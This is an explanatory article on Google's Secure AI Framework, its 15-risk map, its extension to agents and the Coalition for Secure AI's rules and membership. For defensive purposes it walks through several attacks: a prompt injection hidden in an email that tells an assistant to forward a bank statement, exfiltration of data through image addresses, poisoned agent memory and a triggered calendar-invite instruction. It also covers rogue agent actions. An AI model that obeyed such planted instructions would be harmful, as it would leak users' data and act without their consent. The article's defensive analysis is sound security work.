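# Google's Secure AI Framework and the Coalition for Secure AI

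## The 2023 framework: what Google proposed and why

The Secure AI Framework (SAIF) is Google's voluntary guidance on protecting AI systems against theft, tampering and manipulation. Google published it on 8 June 2023 as six broad recommendations, which it calls core elements, with a short guide to applying them. It has since added a chart of 15 risks and a self-assessment, and in July 2024 it co-founded an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI, to continue this work. *Why SAIF?*, a page on the framework's website, describes SAIF as the public version of the framework Google uses to secure its own AI.

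SAIF is voluntary and has no pass mark, so organisations can use as much or as little of it as they choose. It is separate from Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which concerns dangerous capabilities in the most advanced models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes company policies of this kind as plans for managing catastrophic risks.

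AI security means protecting AI systems and their data from attack or misuse. It includes preventing an outsider from tricking a chatbot into disclosing a customer's address, but not judging whether the chatbot's content is harmful, such as when it insults a customer unprompted. Much of the work is the ordinary protection of computers, networks and accounts. The rest arises from the way engineers build AI. A model learns from a large body of data, and what it learns is stored in a file of numbers called weights. An attacker can target the data, the weights, or the text the model reads during use.

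In its launch post, Google named four threats of this kind. One is model theft, as when an intruder on a company's server copies the weights of a model that cost millions to train. Another is data poisoning, in which someone alters the training data to change how the model behaves. A fraudster might add falsified transactions to the records used to train a bank's fraud detector. In prompt injection, a model follows instructions hidden in the material it processes, as when a job applicant writes "rank this candidate first" in white type on a CV and the screening model does so. The fourth is the extraction of confidential training data, as when a user keeps prompting a chatbot until it repeats a private letter word for word.

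### The six elements

Google described each of the six elements in a paragraph of the launch post and set out the tasks it involves in a companion guide, *Secure AI Framework Approach*. Google still lists the same six elements on its safety website.

The first item on the list is to extend existing security foundations to AI. An organisation reviews its present controls (measures that lower a risk, such as encryption or limits on who may open a file), works out which already cover its AI systems, and fills the gaps. It tracks training data and code as it would any other supplies, recording who created each dataset and where it came from. Google also advises retraining existing security staff, arguing that they learn AI faster than a newcomer learns the institution. Its example of an old defence with a new use is the one against SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands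 into a web form and the database runs them. Companies guard against this by cleaning the input. SiliconANGLE's *Google releases Secure AI Framework to help companies protect AI models* (2023) explains that similar software could strip the malicious parts from a prompt before it reaches the model.

The next part is detection and response, in which the organisation monitors the inputs and outputs of its generative AI systems for anomalies, follows intelligence about attacks on AI, and adds AI to its incident response plans. In the guide, Google also tells organisations to prepare content policies against hate speech and violent images, which goes beyond AI security in the strict sense.

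The third element is automation. Google expects attackers to use AI to work at greater scale and wants defenders to do the same. In the guide's example, an AI system reads the code of a malicious program, tells an analyst what the program does, and drafts a YARA rule, a pattern that scanners use to recognise related files. People still decide what counts as a threat and how to respond, since the AI may be biased or wrong.

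The fourth element, harmonising controls, is mostly routine administration. A firm whose departments each buy their own AI tools and follow their own rules pays for overlapping tools and misses gaps in its protection, so Google recommends reviewing AI use periodically and using as few separate tools and control frameworks as possible. Google builds protections into Vertex AI, its platform for cloud customers developing AI applications, so that they are available to every application there.

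Under the fifth element, the organisation keeps testing and adjusting. It hires or assembles a red team, a group that attacks the system with permission, and uses the team's findings to fix specific vulnerabilities and improve its defences generally. With AI, this can include changing the training data or fine-tuning the model (training it further) to handle the attack.

The last element is to assess AI risks in the context of the business. An organisation makes an inventory of its models, rates the risk of each by its use and the sensitivity of its data, and decides which duties belong to the model's developer and which to the firm that deploys it. It also runs automated checks that its models still perform as they should.

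### Four steps for a company with a chatbot

The guide has four steps: understand how the AI will be used, assemble the team, give everyone a primer on AI, and apply the framework's elements. Suppose a furniture retailer wants a website chatbot to answer questions about deliveries and returns.

The retailer begins by working out what problem the chatbot solves and which data it needs. Google puts customer service among the less urgent uses, which need lighter protection than models for healthcare or finance. But it also warns that a public model that takes in whatever people type has different security needs from one that trades stocks. The retailer's chatbot is therefore highly exposed even though the stakes are low, and the stakes rise if it can look up orders or pay refunds. The retailer must also choose between a ready-made model and one of its own, which changes what infrastructure it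 has to secure and how it monitors the model's behaviour.

Google lists nine groups for the team: the owners of the business case, security, cloud engineering, risk and audit, privacy, legal, data science, development, and responsible AI and ethics. Involving them from the start should keep the retailer from having to add privacy or compliance measures later. Few furniture retailers have nine such departments, though, and Google doesn't say which to prioritize.

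The primer covers how engineers develop a model, what a large language model is, and what it does badly. It is mainly for colleagues without a technical background. A lawyer who thinks the chatbot looks up its answers in a database will misjudge the chance that it invents a returns policy.

The retailer can then apply the elements in any order, because Google does not present them as a sequence. It might use the website's existing access tools to let the chatbot see only the logged-in customer's orders. It logs questions and answers, and plans how to respond if the chatbot leaks an address. Software blocks obvious abuse, while a person decides whether to close an account. A red team tries to get the chatbot to grant a refund that isn't owed, and when it succeeds, the retailer fixes the fault and adds the attack to its tests. Finally, the retailer adds the chatbot to the inventory and notes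 what the model's supplier is responsible for.

Each of these measures is sensible, but the retailer had to devise most of them itself. Google tells it to assess its risks and match protection to them, but doesn't say how much protection is enough.

### SAIF as a policy effort

Google wanted SAIF to reach beyond its own customers. It argued in the launch post that the public and private sectors needed a shared framework so that AI models would be secure by default, with protections on unless someone turns them off. It announced five steps toward that goal.

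Google planned to recruit partners and help develop standards. It would work directly with customers and governments through workshops and published advice, and share what its threat-intelligence teams, Mandiant and TAG, learned about attacks involving AI. It would also keep offering secure AI products with partners such as GitLab and Cohesity, and publish open-source tools. Finally, it would expand its bug bounty programme, which pays outside researchers who report flaws, to encourage work on AI. The programme had paid more than $12 million the previous year, according to Phil Venables, chief information security officer of Google Cloud, in SC Media's *Google's Secure AI Framework*. Google later reported that it had expanded the programme to cover vulnerabilities in its AI systems.

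The standards Google had in mind were the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is voluntary and covers all kinds of AI risk, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI that organisations can be certified against. Google said that both drew heavily on two older security standards, the NIST Cybersecurity Framework and ISO/IEC 27001, and that SAIF was consistent with those older standards. The launch post contains no clause-by-clause comparison to support this judgement. The SAIF website claims only that using a framework like SAIF can help an organisation to "potentially meet forthcoming standards".

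Google also pointed to two precedents. The first was Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), a framework it had launched with others for checking that nobody has tampered with software between the programmer and the user. The second was BeyondCorp, its model for controlling access inside the company, which checks each user and device and does not trust a request merely because it comes from the office network. Google credits BeyondCorp with leading to the "zero trust" principles now standard in the industry, and SecurityWeek's *Google Introduces SAIF, a Framework for Secure AI Development and Use* presents SAIF as an attempt to do the same for AI. Google concluded from these precedents that a framework needs a community to maintain it. SAIF in 2023 lacked SLSA's graded levels, which let a software producer say which level it has reached.

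Google's submissions to governments show how it hoped they would use such frameworks. In its *Request for Information* (2022), Google told NIST that it supported a voluntary and flexible risk framework. Within a week of SAIF's launch, OnMSFT's *Google suggests a hub and spoke framework towards regulating AI* (2023) reported that the company had asked the US Commerce Department to spread oversight of AI across existing agencies, with technical guidance from NIST, rather than create a single AI regulator.

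Google's *Response to Request for Comment* (2024) lists SAIF's six elements as advice on preventing the unauthorised release of model weights. The document answered questions from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US agency, about models whose weights anyone can download. Google asked the agency to promote the adoption of such frameworks and to encourage developers to use NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, a guide to writing software with fewer vulnerabilities. In September 2025, Google described SAIF to Australia's Department of Home Affairs in a submission on the country's cyber security strategy (Google, 2025). It asked for baseline rules built on widely accepted industry standards, recognition of one certification scheme by another, and more attention to results than to checklists.

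Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), on the US AI Action Plan, does not mention SAIF. In it, Google asked for policy in line with ISO 42001 and for voluntary technical evaluations under the Commerce Department and NIST. Whether or not it mentions SAIF, Google generally asks governments to build on voluntary standards that the industry already uses, which would also require little new from Google.

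### Reception in 2023

Most early commentators approved of SAIF but found it short on detail. Mashable, reposted by techandroidgu (2023), called it "somewhat thinly sketched" and thought it might come to nothing or become a standard. NIST's 2014 cybersecurity framework had become a standard, but NIST is a government body, and Mashable questioned how much authority Google would have with rivals such as OpenAI.

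The practitioners in Enterprise Security Tech's *Expert Sound Off* (2023) were kinder. John Bambenek of the security firm Netenrich said that nobody knew yet what a penetration test of an AI system looked like, and that the industry was "making it up on the fly". Bambenek saw this as a reason to publish something and revise it later. Sounil Yu of JupiterOne called SAIF a great start and asked for a bridge from current controls to those AI specifically needs. Yu also hoped that early attention to safety would keep AI systems from acting against human values, a problem SAIF does not address. In *Google SAIF Initiative Proposes Framework for Securing AI Systems*, Joe Murphy of DeepBrain AI judged SAIF to be one small piece of what Microsoft had just proposed in its blueprint for AI governance. That is true, but Microsoft was advising governments on laws and regulation, while Google was advising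 organisations on defending their systems.

Techzine's *Google's Secure AI Framework democratizes responsible AI use* describes much of SAIF as "familiar territory" from conventional software. Google's Venables had made a similar point to Axios in *Google lays out its vision for securing AI* (2023), saying that mature organisations already followed many of these practices elsewhere and that basic measures could manage many of the risks of AI. Google worried that companies rushing to adopt AI would treat security as an afterthought, as people had with social media.

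Much of the framework is ordinary security advice. Encryption, access limits, incident plans, red teams and inventories would all belong in a guide to securing a payroll system. They are also useful against model theft, because the same controls protect model weights and payroll data. Some of the advice is specific to AI, such as tracing the origin of training data, monitoring a model's output and retraining it after an attack. But Google offers least on the newest threat, prompt injection. The implementation guide mentions it once, in a line telling organisations to keep up with new attacks. In the launch post, Google compared it to SQL injection and claimed only that cleaning the input would "help". The comparison is only partly accurate. A programmer can stop SQL injection by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately, but a language model receives its instructions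 and the material it is to process as one run of text, so a filter has to guess which words are an attack.

Soon afterwards, *Securing AI*, a Google Cloud paper by staff members Chuvakin, Stone and Popova-Jones, went through eight areas of security, from governance to availability, to separate what AI changes from what stays the same. The announcement, in Security Boulevard's *New Paper* (2023), explained that the paper set aside debates about the fate of humanity to focus on what large organisations face today. Building on existing practice has continued to attract support. In March 2026, NIST received more than 80 substantive comments on securing agents, which are AI systems that take actions through tools or other software. The first lesson that the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) drew from them was to extend the existing regime rather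 than build a new one.

The more lasting complaint was that SAIF lacked detail. In June 2023, Piyush Pandey of the software company Pathlock said that SAIF would become relevant only once someone defined its controls. He compared it to Sarbanes-Oxley, the US law on corporate financial reporting, which created an industry for testing controls. Two and a half years later, in *Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud*, Curry and Chuvakin (2025) called the original SAIF a conceptual guide and acknowledged that customers had been asking for more detail on how to implement it.

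## The risk map: from Google's list to a shared document

In October 2024, Google partly answered the complaint about detail by launching a website for SAIF. The site's main feature is the SAIF Risk Map, a chart of 15 risks that shows where each one arises in building and using an AI system, and which controls address it. Google had told organisations to assess their risks in the 2023 framework, and the map gave them a list to start from.

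### How the map works

Google's *SAIF risk map components* divides AI development into four areas. The data area covers data sources, filtering and processing, and the finished training set. The infrastructure area covers code, model training and testing, the storage of data and models, and the systems that run the deployed model. The model area covers the model and the software that checks its inputs and outputs. The application area covers the product people use and any agents or plugins it calls. Data has its own area because in AI it serves part of the purpose that code serves in ordinary software.

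Google's *SAIF Risk Map*, an online tour of the chart, marks three points for each risk. "Introduced" marks the components where the risk can enter, "exposed" those where someone can notice or run into it, and "mitigated" those where an organisation can do something about it. These points are often in different places. For example, an attacker may poison data on a public website before a company collects it, and the company may notice only when the finished model misbehaves. The best place to act is between those two points, where the company cleans the data and restricts access to it.

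Google also assigns each risk to model creators, who train or develop models, to model consumers, who build products with them, or to both. "Consumer" here means a company like the furniture retailer with its chatbot, not the shopper who types questions into it. A company that tunes someone else's model counts as a creator. A company that stores or runs a model on its own machines takes on the creator's concerns about storing and serving it, which a company using the model over the internet can mostly leave to the supplier.

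The table sorts the 15 risks by the area where each mainly arises and by who can mitigate it, according to Google's *Risks*. A few, such as sensitive data disclosure, arise in more than one area.

| Area | Creators | Both | Consumers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Data poisoning; unauthorised training data; excessive data handling | | |
| Infrastructure | Model source tampering | Model exfiltration; model deployment tampering | |
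| Model | | Prompt injection; model evasion; sensitive data disclosure; inferred sensitive data | Insecure model output |
| Application | | | Denial of ML service; model reverse engineering; insecure integrated component; rogue actions |

Model exfiltration is the theft of the model itself, while reverse engineering means copying it by asking it thousands of questions and training an imitation on the answers. In model evasion, a small change to the input produces a wrong result, as when stickers on a stop sign keep a self-driving car from recognising it. Denial of ML service includes "sponge examples", inputs designed to use as much computing power as possible, which can drain a phone's battery if the model runs on the phone. An insecure integrated component is a flawed plugin or library used with the model. Insecure model output is output that a company passes on unchecked, such as a promotional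 email in which the model has included a link to malware.

Some entries on the map don't require an attacker, such as a company training on unlicensed data or keeping its users' data for too long. Another is inferred sensitive data. If a model infers someone's politics from the accounts they follow, Google says a correct guess can count as a privacy incident, but treats a wrong one as a factual error.

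### One email, three risks

Suppose an assistant can read a user's email and send messages. An attacker sends the user an email with a line in white type telling the assistant to find the latest bank statement and forward it to a given address. The user, who can't see the line, asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail.

The first risk is prompt injection. Google treats it as inherent in the model and calls this variety indirect because the instructions come from a document, not the user. The second is a rogue action, an unintended act by an agent, which occurs if the assistant forwards the statement. A developer introduced this risk earlier by connecting the model to a tool that sends mail. The third is sensitive data disclosure, which occurs once the statement reaches the stranger.

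Google's risks page lists three controls for each of these three risks. Output validation is on all three lists, so there are seven different controls in total. Five of them could stop the attack, and the email would reach them in roughly this order.

Input validation uses a filter to remove the hidden line or flag the message before it reaches the model. Adversarial training and testing should make the model harder to fool. Its creator can train it on such tricks, and the company building the assistant can plant hostile emails in a test mailbox. Output validation checks what the model produces, and might hold back a message that carries an attachment to an unknown address. Google assigns these three controls to both creators and consumers. It assigns the other two, agent permissions and agent user control, only to consumers. The company could let the assistant draft messages but not send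 them, or require the user to approve each one.

The remaining two controls, both listed under data disclosure, would do little here. Creators are responsible for privacy-enhancing technologies, which remove or disguise personal details in training data, but the bank statement is in the mailbox, not there. Creators and consumers are both responsible for user data management, which means storing and using prompts and logs only as the user has agreed. It won't stop the email, though it may reduce what an attacker can later find in the logs.

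A developer who starts from Google's *Controls* gets a different answer. It lists 24 controls with the risks each addresses, and eight of them apply to sensitive data disclosure, including agent permissions and user approval. This is the better list for this case. Rogue actions have four controls instead of three. The pages also differ on insecure model output. The risks page lists output validation as the remedy, while the only specific remedy on the controls page is adversarial training and testing. For both pages, these counts exclude general measures, such as red teaming and incident response, because Google wants organisations to apply them to every risk.

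Google doesn't say how strong any of these controls must be. The map doesn't specify what share of hostile emails a company's filter should catch, or how many may succeed against the assistant in testing before the company should withdraw it. Google also doesn't estimate how likely the attack is or rank the 15 risks. Where creators and consumers share a duty, it doesn't say which part belongs to whom, so each can blame the other after a failure.

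A filter or a trained model works only if it recognises the attack, and Google calls input handling an area "ripe for more research and development". Permission limits and user approval don't depend on recognising the attack, so they deserve the most weight of the five. But an assistant that asks for approval before every message saves less time, and a user who approves fifty messages a day may stop reading them.

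Google has gone further for its own customers. Curry and Beanish's *Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud* lists, for each control, the protections already built into Google Cloud and the optional products a customer should consider adding. Organisations that use another cloud supplier have to find the equivalents themselves.

### The questionnaire of 2024

The website opened with a self-assessment, which *SAIF Risk Assessment* (Adkins and Venables, 2024) presented as a way to turn SAIF "from a conceptual framework into an actionable checklist".

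Google's *Risk Self Assessment* has 13 questions. The first asks how the organisation uses generative AI. Most of the others ask whether it has a particular protection, such as a complete inventory of its models and datasets, a way to detect tampering, or a defence against mass queries. The last asks whether it builds or deploys agents that can act on someone's behalf.

The report appears at once and sorts the risks into those relevant to the organisation and those it has already mitigated. For each risk, it gives a short description, controls that may help, and the questions the result depends on. It gives no overall score. Google doesn't collect the answers, though users can share their reports. It offers the tool as a way to start conversations and disclaims liability for any use of it.

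The result depends on the accuracy of the answers, and the organisation decides for itself whether its access controls are "robust". The treatment of agents is also crude. The result for rogue actions depends only on the last question, and no question covers what an agent is allowed to do or whether a person approves its actions. An email assistant that can only write drafts would therefore get the same result as one that can send any email to anyone.

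### SAIF 2.0 and agents

By the end of 2025 Google had extended SAIF to agents, under the name SAIF 2.0. Google's *Focus on Agents* divides an agent into four parts. The first gathers the user's request, the developer's standing instructions and whatever else the agent can see, and must separate trusted commands from everything else. A reasoning core then plans the steps and revises the plan as results come in. The third part, which Google calls orchestration, includes the agent's memory, its tools and the documents it retrieves. The last part, response rendering, displays the answer in the user's browser or app.

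This finer division shows ways the email attack can succeed that are hard to see on the original map. If the assistant saves the attacker's line in its memory, the attack can recur in later sessions. Rendering can also leak data in a way that is harder to notice. The assistant might include in its summary an image whose web address contains text from the bank statement. When the app loads the image, it sends that text to the attacker's server, even if the assistant has no permission to send email.

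Google also describes an instruction hidden in a calendar invitation that has no effect until the user says an unrelated word, and then makes the agent open the front door. Rogue actions in Google's examples can also be accidental, as when an agent emails the wrong Mike.

The extension's principles are in its three controls. The first is that people should approve any action that changes their data or that the agent takes on their behalf. The second is that an agent should have the least access its current task requires. An assistant summarising mail, for example, doesn't need to be able to send it. The third control, observability, is new and means logging the agent's actions, tool use and reasoning so that others can check them. With a log, the company could see what data left and when, although logging wouldn't have stopped the bank statement from leaving. Google assigns all three controls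 to model consumers.

Google also has a questionnaire for agents, the *Agent Risk Self Assessment*. Its seven questions cover the agent's identity and access rights, its logs, human oversight, safeguards in the underlying model, limits built into the tools, screening of inputs and outputs, and testing against prompt injection. Its report covers only rogue actions and sensitive data disclosure, and separates the measures already in place from those that need consideration. The questionnaire would distinguish the assistant that drafts from the one that sends freely, which the 2024 questionnaire could not do. But it asks only whether the organisation has tested its agent against prompt injection, so an agent that failed every test would get the same "yes" as one that passed.

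### The donation to CoSAI

On 16 September 2025 Google gave the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) the data behind the map, which included the descriptions of components, risks and controls. OASIS Open, the nonprofit consortium that hosts the coalition, announced the donation in *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI* (2025). CoSAI committed to developing the material further as the CoSAI Risk Map, or CoSAI-RM. Google kept its own website, with a separate copy of the map and both questionnaires, and in December 2026 it still divided duties there between creators and consumers.

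Adkins said the donation would let organisations of all sizes use the principles by which Google protects its own systems. Those principles were already free to read on Google's website, but the donation gave people outside Google the chance to change the map. J.R. Rao of IBM, who co-chairs CoSAI's Technical Steering Committee, expected it to speed up the coalition's work, especially on risk governance. A special interest group in CoSAI's risk governance workstream is now in charge of the map.

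CoSAI keeps the map in a public repository named secure-ai-tooling on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The files are in YAML, a plain-text format that both people and programs can read, so a company can load the risks and controls into its compliance software or check them automatically whenever its programmers change something. When a contributor edits the files, automated tests confirm that risks, controls and components refer to one another consistently. Such tests are a good way to catch mismatches like those between Google's two pages. In October 2025, CoSAI replaced the map's single box for agents and plugins with a detailed breakdown much like Google's.

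In a larger change, CoSAI's guide to the map, as of June 2026, has seven roles in place of Google's two. The number is not quite settled, since CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), which the coalition approved that May, lists eight: model providers, data providers, platform providers, those who run models for others, suppliers of agent software, application developers, governance teams and users. In April, the front page of the repository still described only creators and consumers.

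The finer division helps clarify who is responsible for what. In one CoSAI example, similar to the email case, a prompt injection makes a customer service chatbot reveal personal data. The model provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility and for documenting its known weaknesses, and the platform provider for keeping customers' systems separate from each other. The application developer is responsible for the filters and for limiting what the chatbot can reach. The organisation that deploys the chatbot must have classified its data, decided which data the chatbot may use, and prepared for incidents. Google's scheme would class both the developer and the deploying organisation as model consumers, although they may be different companies. CoSAI still doesn't say how good the developer's filters have to be.

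Google's donation included its 2024 questionnaire, which CoSAI has since archived and replaced with an online explorer. Users identify their roles and see the risks and controls linked to them, again without a score. Omar Santos of Cisco, who co-chairs the coalition's Project Governing Board, has proposed a four-phase method for using the map. The method, which CoSAI publicised in December 2025, starts with an assessment by role and ends with adding security checks to everyday software development.

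CoSAI has also linked the map to four frameworks that security teams already use. MITRE ATLAS catalogues attacks on AI systems, and STRIDE is Microsoft's scheme for sorting software threats into six types. The other two are NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and a list, published by the software security group OWASP, of the ten main risks of language model applications. In the email example, prompt injection corresponds to the first entry on the OWASP list and to an ATLAS technique of the same name. The rogue action falls under OWASP's category of excessive agency, and the lost bank statement falls under information disclosure in STRIDE. A team that already reports its risks in OWASP's terms can find the matching controls without learning a new vocabulary.

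These links are rougher than they look. CoSAI made them in November 2025 for all 15 risks but only eight controls, describes them as a best effort, and notes that none of the four bodies has endorsed them (CoSAI, 2025). Four risks, including unauthorised training data, have no direct counterpart in ATLAS, which catalogues attacks rather than breaches of policy. The links to NIST need particular care because CoSAI's key explains the prefix MS as "Manage", while NIST uses it for "Measure". The map also had no counterpart to OWASP's entry on weaknesses in the databases from which models retrieve documents. CoSAI has since added a risk for the poisoning of such databases and several risks concerning agents, so its list is now longer than Google's.

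In July 2026 CoSAI still featured the repository among its main projects on GitHub, where anyone may contribute without paying for membership. But as of April CoSAI had published no formal release of the map, so a company that wants to build on a fixed version has to save a copy and note the date.

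## The coalition: founding, members, rules and rival groups

The Coalition for Secure AI, which now maintains the shared risk map, grew out of Google's view that a security framework needs a community to support it. Adkins and Venables (2024), in *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations*, wrote that Google had spent the past year organizing the group. They announced it at the Aspen Security Forum on 18 July 2024.

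Fourteen organisations founded the Coalition for Secure AI. OASIS Open (2024) named six of them as Premier Sponsors, the tier that pays most: Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, NVIDIA and PayPal. The other eight were Amazon, Anthropic, Cisco, Chainguard, Cohere, GenLab, OpenAI and Wiz. Mashable asked in 2023 how much authority Google would have with rivals such as OpenAI. The list of founders only partly answered that question, because sponsors agree to pay dues and may take part in the work, but no rule obliges them to follow what the coalition publishes.

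### What the charter covers

CoSAI's *OP Charter* (OP stands for "open project", the type of group OASIS Open hosts) described AI security as fragmented, with often inconsistent guidelines for developers. The founders planned to share practices, tools and methods so that developers, whatever their experience or budget, could build systems that are secure by design, meaning that security is planned from the start.

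The coalition's scope covers building, integrating, deploying and operating AI systems securely, and it aims to reduce security risks specific to AI. The founders' examples include model theft, data poisoning, prompt injection, extraction of confidential training data and "scaled abuse prevention", which they don't define. They also list attacks that infer private information from a model, such as whether a particular patient's record was in its training data.

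CoSAI's scope excludes misinformation, hallucinations, hateful or abusive content, bias, malware generation, phishing content generation, and other topics in content safety. Most of these are easy to separate from the coalition's work, but malware is harder. Someone who gets a model to write malicious code is using the model against a third party, so preventing it is outside the scope. Yet one of the coalition's first three workstreams, the standing groups that write its guidance, was to prepare defenders for the offensive abilities of AI models. CoSAI can therefore advise a hospital on withstanding an attack that a model helped to write, but it can't advise the model's developer on making the model refuse to help write one.

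The sponsors can't easily widen CoSAI's scope, because OASIS Open's *Open Project Rules* (2022) allow a project's board only to narrow its scope or clear up an ambiguity. The original wording was already broad enough to include agents, and by June 2025 CoSAI had added a fourth workstream for them. The first three cover the software supply chain, defenders and risk governance.

The charter also kept SAIF and every other member's in-house work separate from the coalition, though members could contribute parts of their work later. Google's competitors could therefore join without adopting a Google framework, and Google kept all of SAIF to itself until it chose to donate the map's data in September 2025.

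The founders fell behind their timetable. They promised a survey paper from each workstream by the end of 2024 and a media event to publicise the findings by the first quarter of 2025. OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Welcomes Palo Alto Networks and Snyk* (2025) announced the first of these papers, on the supply chain, in late June.

### Who pays and who decides

A Premier Sponsor pays $70,000 a year, according to CoSAI's *Join Us*. Other companies join as General Sponsors and pay according to their size, from $2,600 for those with fewer than 10 employees to $31,500 for those with 2,000 or more. Universities, nonprofit trade associations and some government agencies pay $1,300. At list price, the ten Premier Sponsors of February 2026 would bring in $700,000 a year. Their fees help pay for administration, legal work on intellectual property, events and publicity.

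Each sponsor may appoint one voting member to the Project Governing Board, regardless of how much it pays. A start-up with nine employees pays about one twenty-seventh as much as Google and has the same vote. The Technical Steering Committee, which oversees the technical work, also adds one voting member. The board decides the budget and the workstreams and gives final approval to publications.

A sponsor's right to a seat on that committee depends on its tier and when it joined. Under the governance rules that CoSAI (2024) adopted in August 2024 and amended in October 2025, Premier and Founding Sponsors may each appoint one representative. A large company that joins today as a General Sponsor gets a vote on the board but no seat on the committee. People from outside the sponsors can hold at most one committee seat per active workstream, and the board chooses them by consensus. With four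 workstreams, the limit is four seats, although the text of the rules still gives the number as three. If all ten Premier Sponsors and the nine founders now outside that tier appointed representatives, sponsors would hold 19 seats.

Intel started as a Premier Sponsor but had left that tier by June 2025. A month later, OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Marks First Anniversary* (2025) quoted it among the General Sponsors. The change saves Intel $38,500 a year at list price, and because it is a founder, it can still appoint people to both bodies.

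Google agreed in 2025 to buy Wiz, another founder, and the rules probably allow one owner to control two votes. They bar any "legal entity" from holding more than one voting seat on the committee, but a subsidiary is normally a separate legal entity. There is already a precedent on the board, as IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat were both sponsors in July 2025, each with the right to appoint a member. To prevent any organisation from gaining a second vote on the board, the committee must choose its representative there from the non-sponsor seats. However, a company could still gain a second board vote by buying a fellow sponsor, without breaking that rule.

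### From a draft to a release

Nobody has to pay to do technical work for CoSAI. Suppose a university researcher wants the coalition to publish advice on securing email assistants. The researcher signs a contributor licence agreement, joins the agents workstream's mailing list and posts a draft in its public GitHub repository. If the researcher represents the university, the university must also sign the agreement. Other contributors comment and propose changes. For a major change, the author should allow at least seven working days for comments. A change goes through unless someone objects, a rule called "lazy consensus".

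To get final approval for a document, the workstream's leads, who need not work for a sponsor, first secure agreement among the contributors. They then send the document to the steering committee and the board together for a five-day review. The committee votes, and approval needs a majority of all its voting members, whether or not they attend. The board then holds a call for consensus lasting three to five days, or a vote if someone requests one. It can't delegate this decision to the committee.

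OASIS Open also requires 14 days' notice to all contributors before the board begins its call. The review and the committee's vote can happen during those two weeks, so a document could in principle pass in about 17 days. The researcher can comment throughout but can vote in either body only by holding one of the few non-sponsor seats.

The result is an official release, which anyone may copy and adapt under an open licence. Before it can become an OASIS Standard, the board must approve it as a specification by a special majority and then receive three statements from organisations that have used it. It must then go through a public review and another round of approval at OASIS Open.

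### Can the large vendors steer it?

Companies that sell AI have an interest in what counts as good practice. A model developer may prefer guidance that leaves most of the work to its customers, and a security firm may like guidance that calls for the kind of product it sells. Employees of founding sponsors also hold the leading posts. CoSAI's GitHub page lists David LaBianca of Google and Cisco's Santos as co-chairs of the board, and Akila Srinivasan of Anthropic and IBM's Rao as co-chairs of the steering committee. The host, OASIS Open, is not fully independent of the sponsors either. Its *Board of Directors* page lists directors from EY, Anthropic, NVIDIA and Microsoft, all CoSAI sponsors.

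The Premier Sponsors are, however, a minority on the governing board if the smaller members use their votes. OASIS Open requires projects to keep their discussions and decision records public, and forbids anyone to delete contributions. A contributor whom the chairs exclude from a meeting or decision can appeal to OASIS Open's administrator. Board members promise not to enforce patents that others would need to use to follow an approved specification, and the board may not give any one product privileged status as the way to implement it.

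These rules make it hard for a company to buy extra votes with higher dues or to hide a decision. They do less to limit a large company's influence over the agenda. A large vendor can pay several engineers to draft CoSAI documents in working hours, which a nine-person start-up can't, and no rule requires the board to open a workstream on a subject its sponsors would rather avoid. It is hard to tell whether this has skewed the guidance in sponsors' favour. In its framework on shared responsibility, CoSAI gave model providers duties of their own, though several of its sponsors are model providers. CoSAI doesn't specify how well a control must work, which suits any company that would have to meet such a standard, but Google's map had the same gap before the coalition took it over, so sponsor pressure isn't needed to explain it.

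### Changes in membership

The coalition grew fastest at the start. OASIS Open's *OASIS Coalition for Secure AI Welcomes EY, Protect AI, Trend Micro* (2024) announced four new Premier Sponsors in September 2024 (EY, Protect AI, Trend Micro and Zscaler) and 16 General Sponsors, including Dell, Mozilla and Thomson Reuters. With the founders, there were now 34 named organisations, given in the announcement as "more than 30". By June 2025 there were 45. Palo Alto Networks and Snyk had joined as Premier Sponsors and Intel had left that tier, bringing the number of Premier Sponsors to eleven. In July, OASIS Open put the number of partners at more than 45.

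Meta joined as a Premier Sponsor on 3 February 2026. OASIS Open's *Meta Joins Coalition for Secure AI as Premier Sponsor* (2026) lists nine others: EY, Google, IBM, Microsoft, NVIDIA, PayPal, Snyk, Trend Micro and Zscaler. Palo Alto Networks and Protect AI were no longer listed, with no explanation. The announcement describes the membership as "rapidly expanding" but puts it at more than 40. Both phrases could fit a small rise or a small fall, so the safest conclusion is that growth had slowed sharply after the first year.

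Most of the sponsors in these announcements sell AI, computing or security products. PayPal is an exception, but few sponsors are organisations like the furniture retailer, which would mainly use the guidance. Such organisations rely largely on non-sponsoring contributors and the non-sponsor seats to represent their interests.

CoSAI was slow to fill those seats. In March 2025, eight months after the launch, van der Veer (2025) told colleagues at OWASP in *CosAI welcomes OWASP!* that CoSAI's board had voted unanimously to invite OWASP onto the steering committee. OWASP would be the committee's first member from outside the sponsors. By July 2026 CoSAI (2026) had also welcomed the AI Alliance and the Cloud Security Alliance, two of the organisations the founders had named in the charter as ones to work with. All three bring knowledge from outside the paying membership. None is a university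 or a public agency, although CoSAI's *Mission and Scope* describes the appointed seats as places for academic, nonprofit and government members.

### MOSAIC

CoSAI's founders complained in 2024 about inconsistent guidance, and CoSAI then began publishing guidance of its own. On 21 April 2026, at an invitation-only forum in Arlington, it and six other organisations formed MOSAIC (Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination), a group meant to reconcile such work. The others were OWASP, NIST, the Cloud Security Alliance, the security training organisation SANS Institute, the Center for Internet Security (CIS) and the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning. The OWASP AI Exchange, a project that van der Veer founded, convened the forum.

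SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026) describes a practitioner who opens ten documents from ten respected bodies and finds ten definitions of "AI risk". In support, it cites a survey in which 60 percent of organisations said their teams lacked the skills to defend against current threats, and 27 percent reported breaches linked to such gaps. These figures are about skills and don't show that conflicting guidance caused any of the breaches. The complaint about conflicting definitions is still believable, because even CoSAI's own documents differ on the number of roles.

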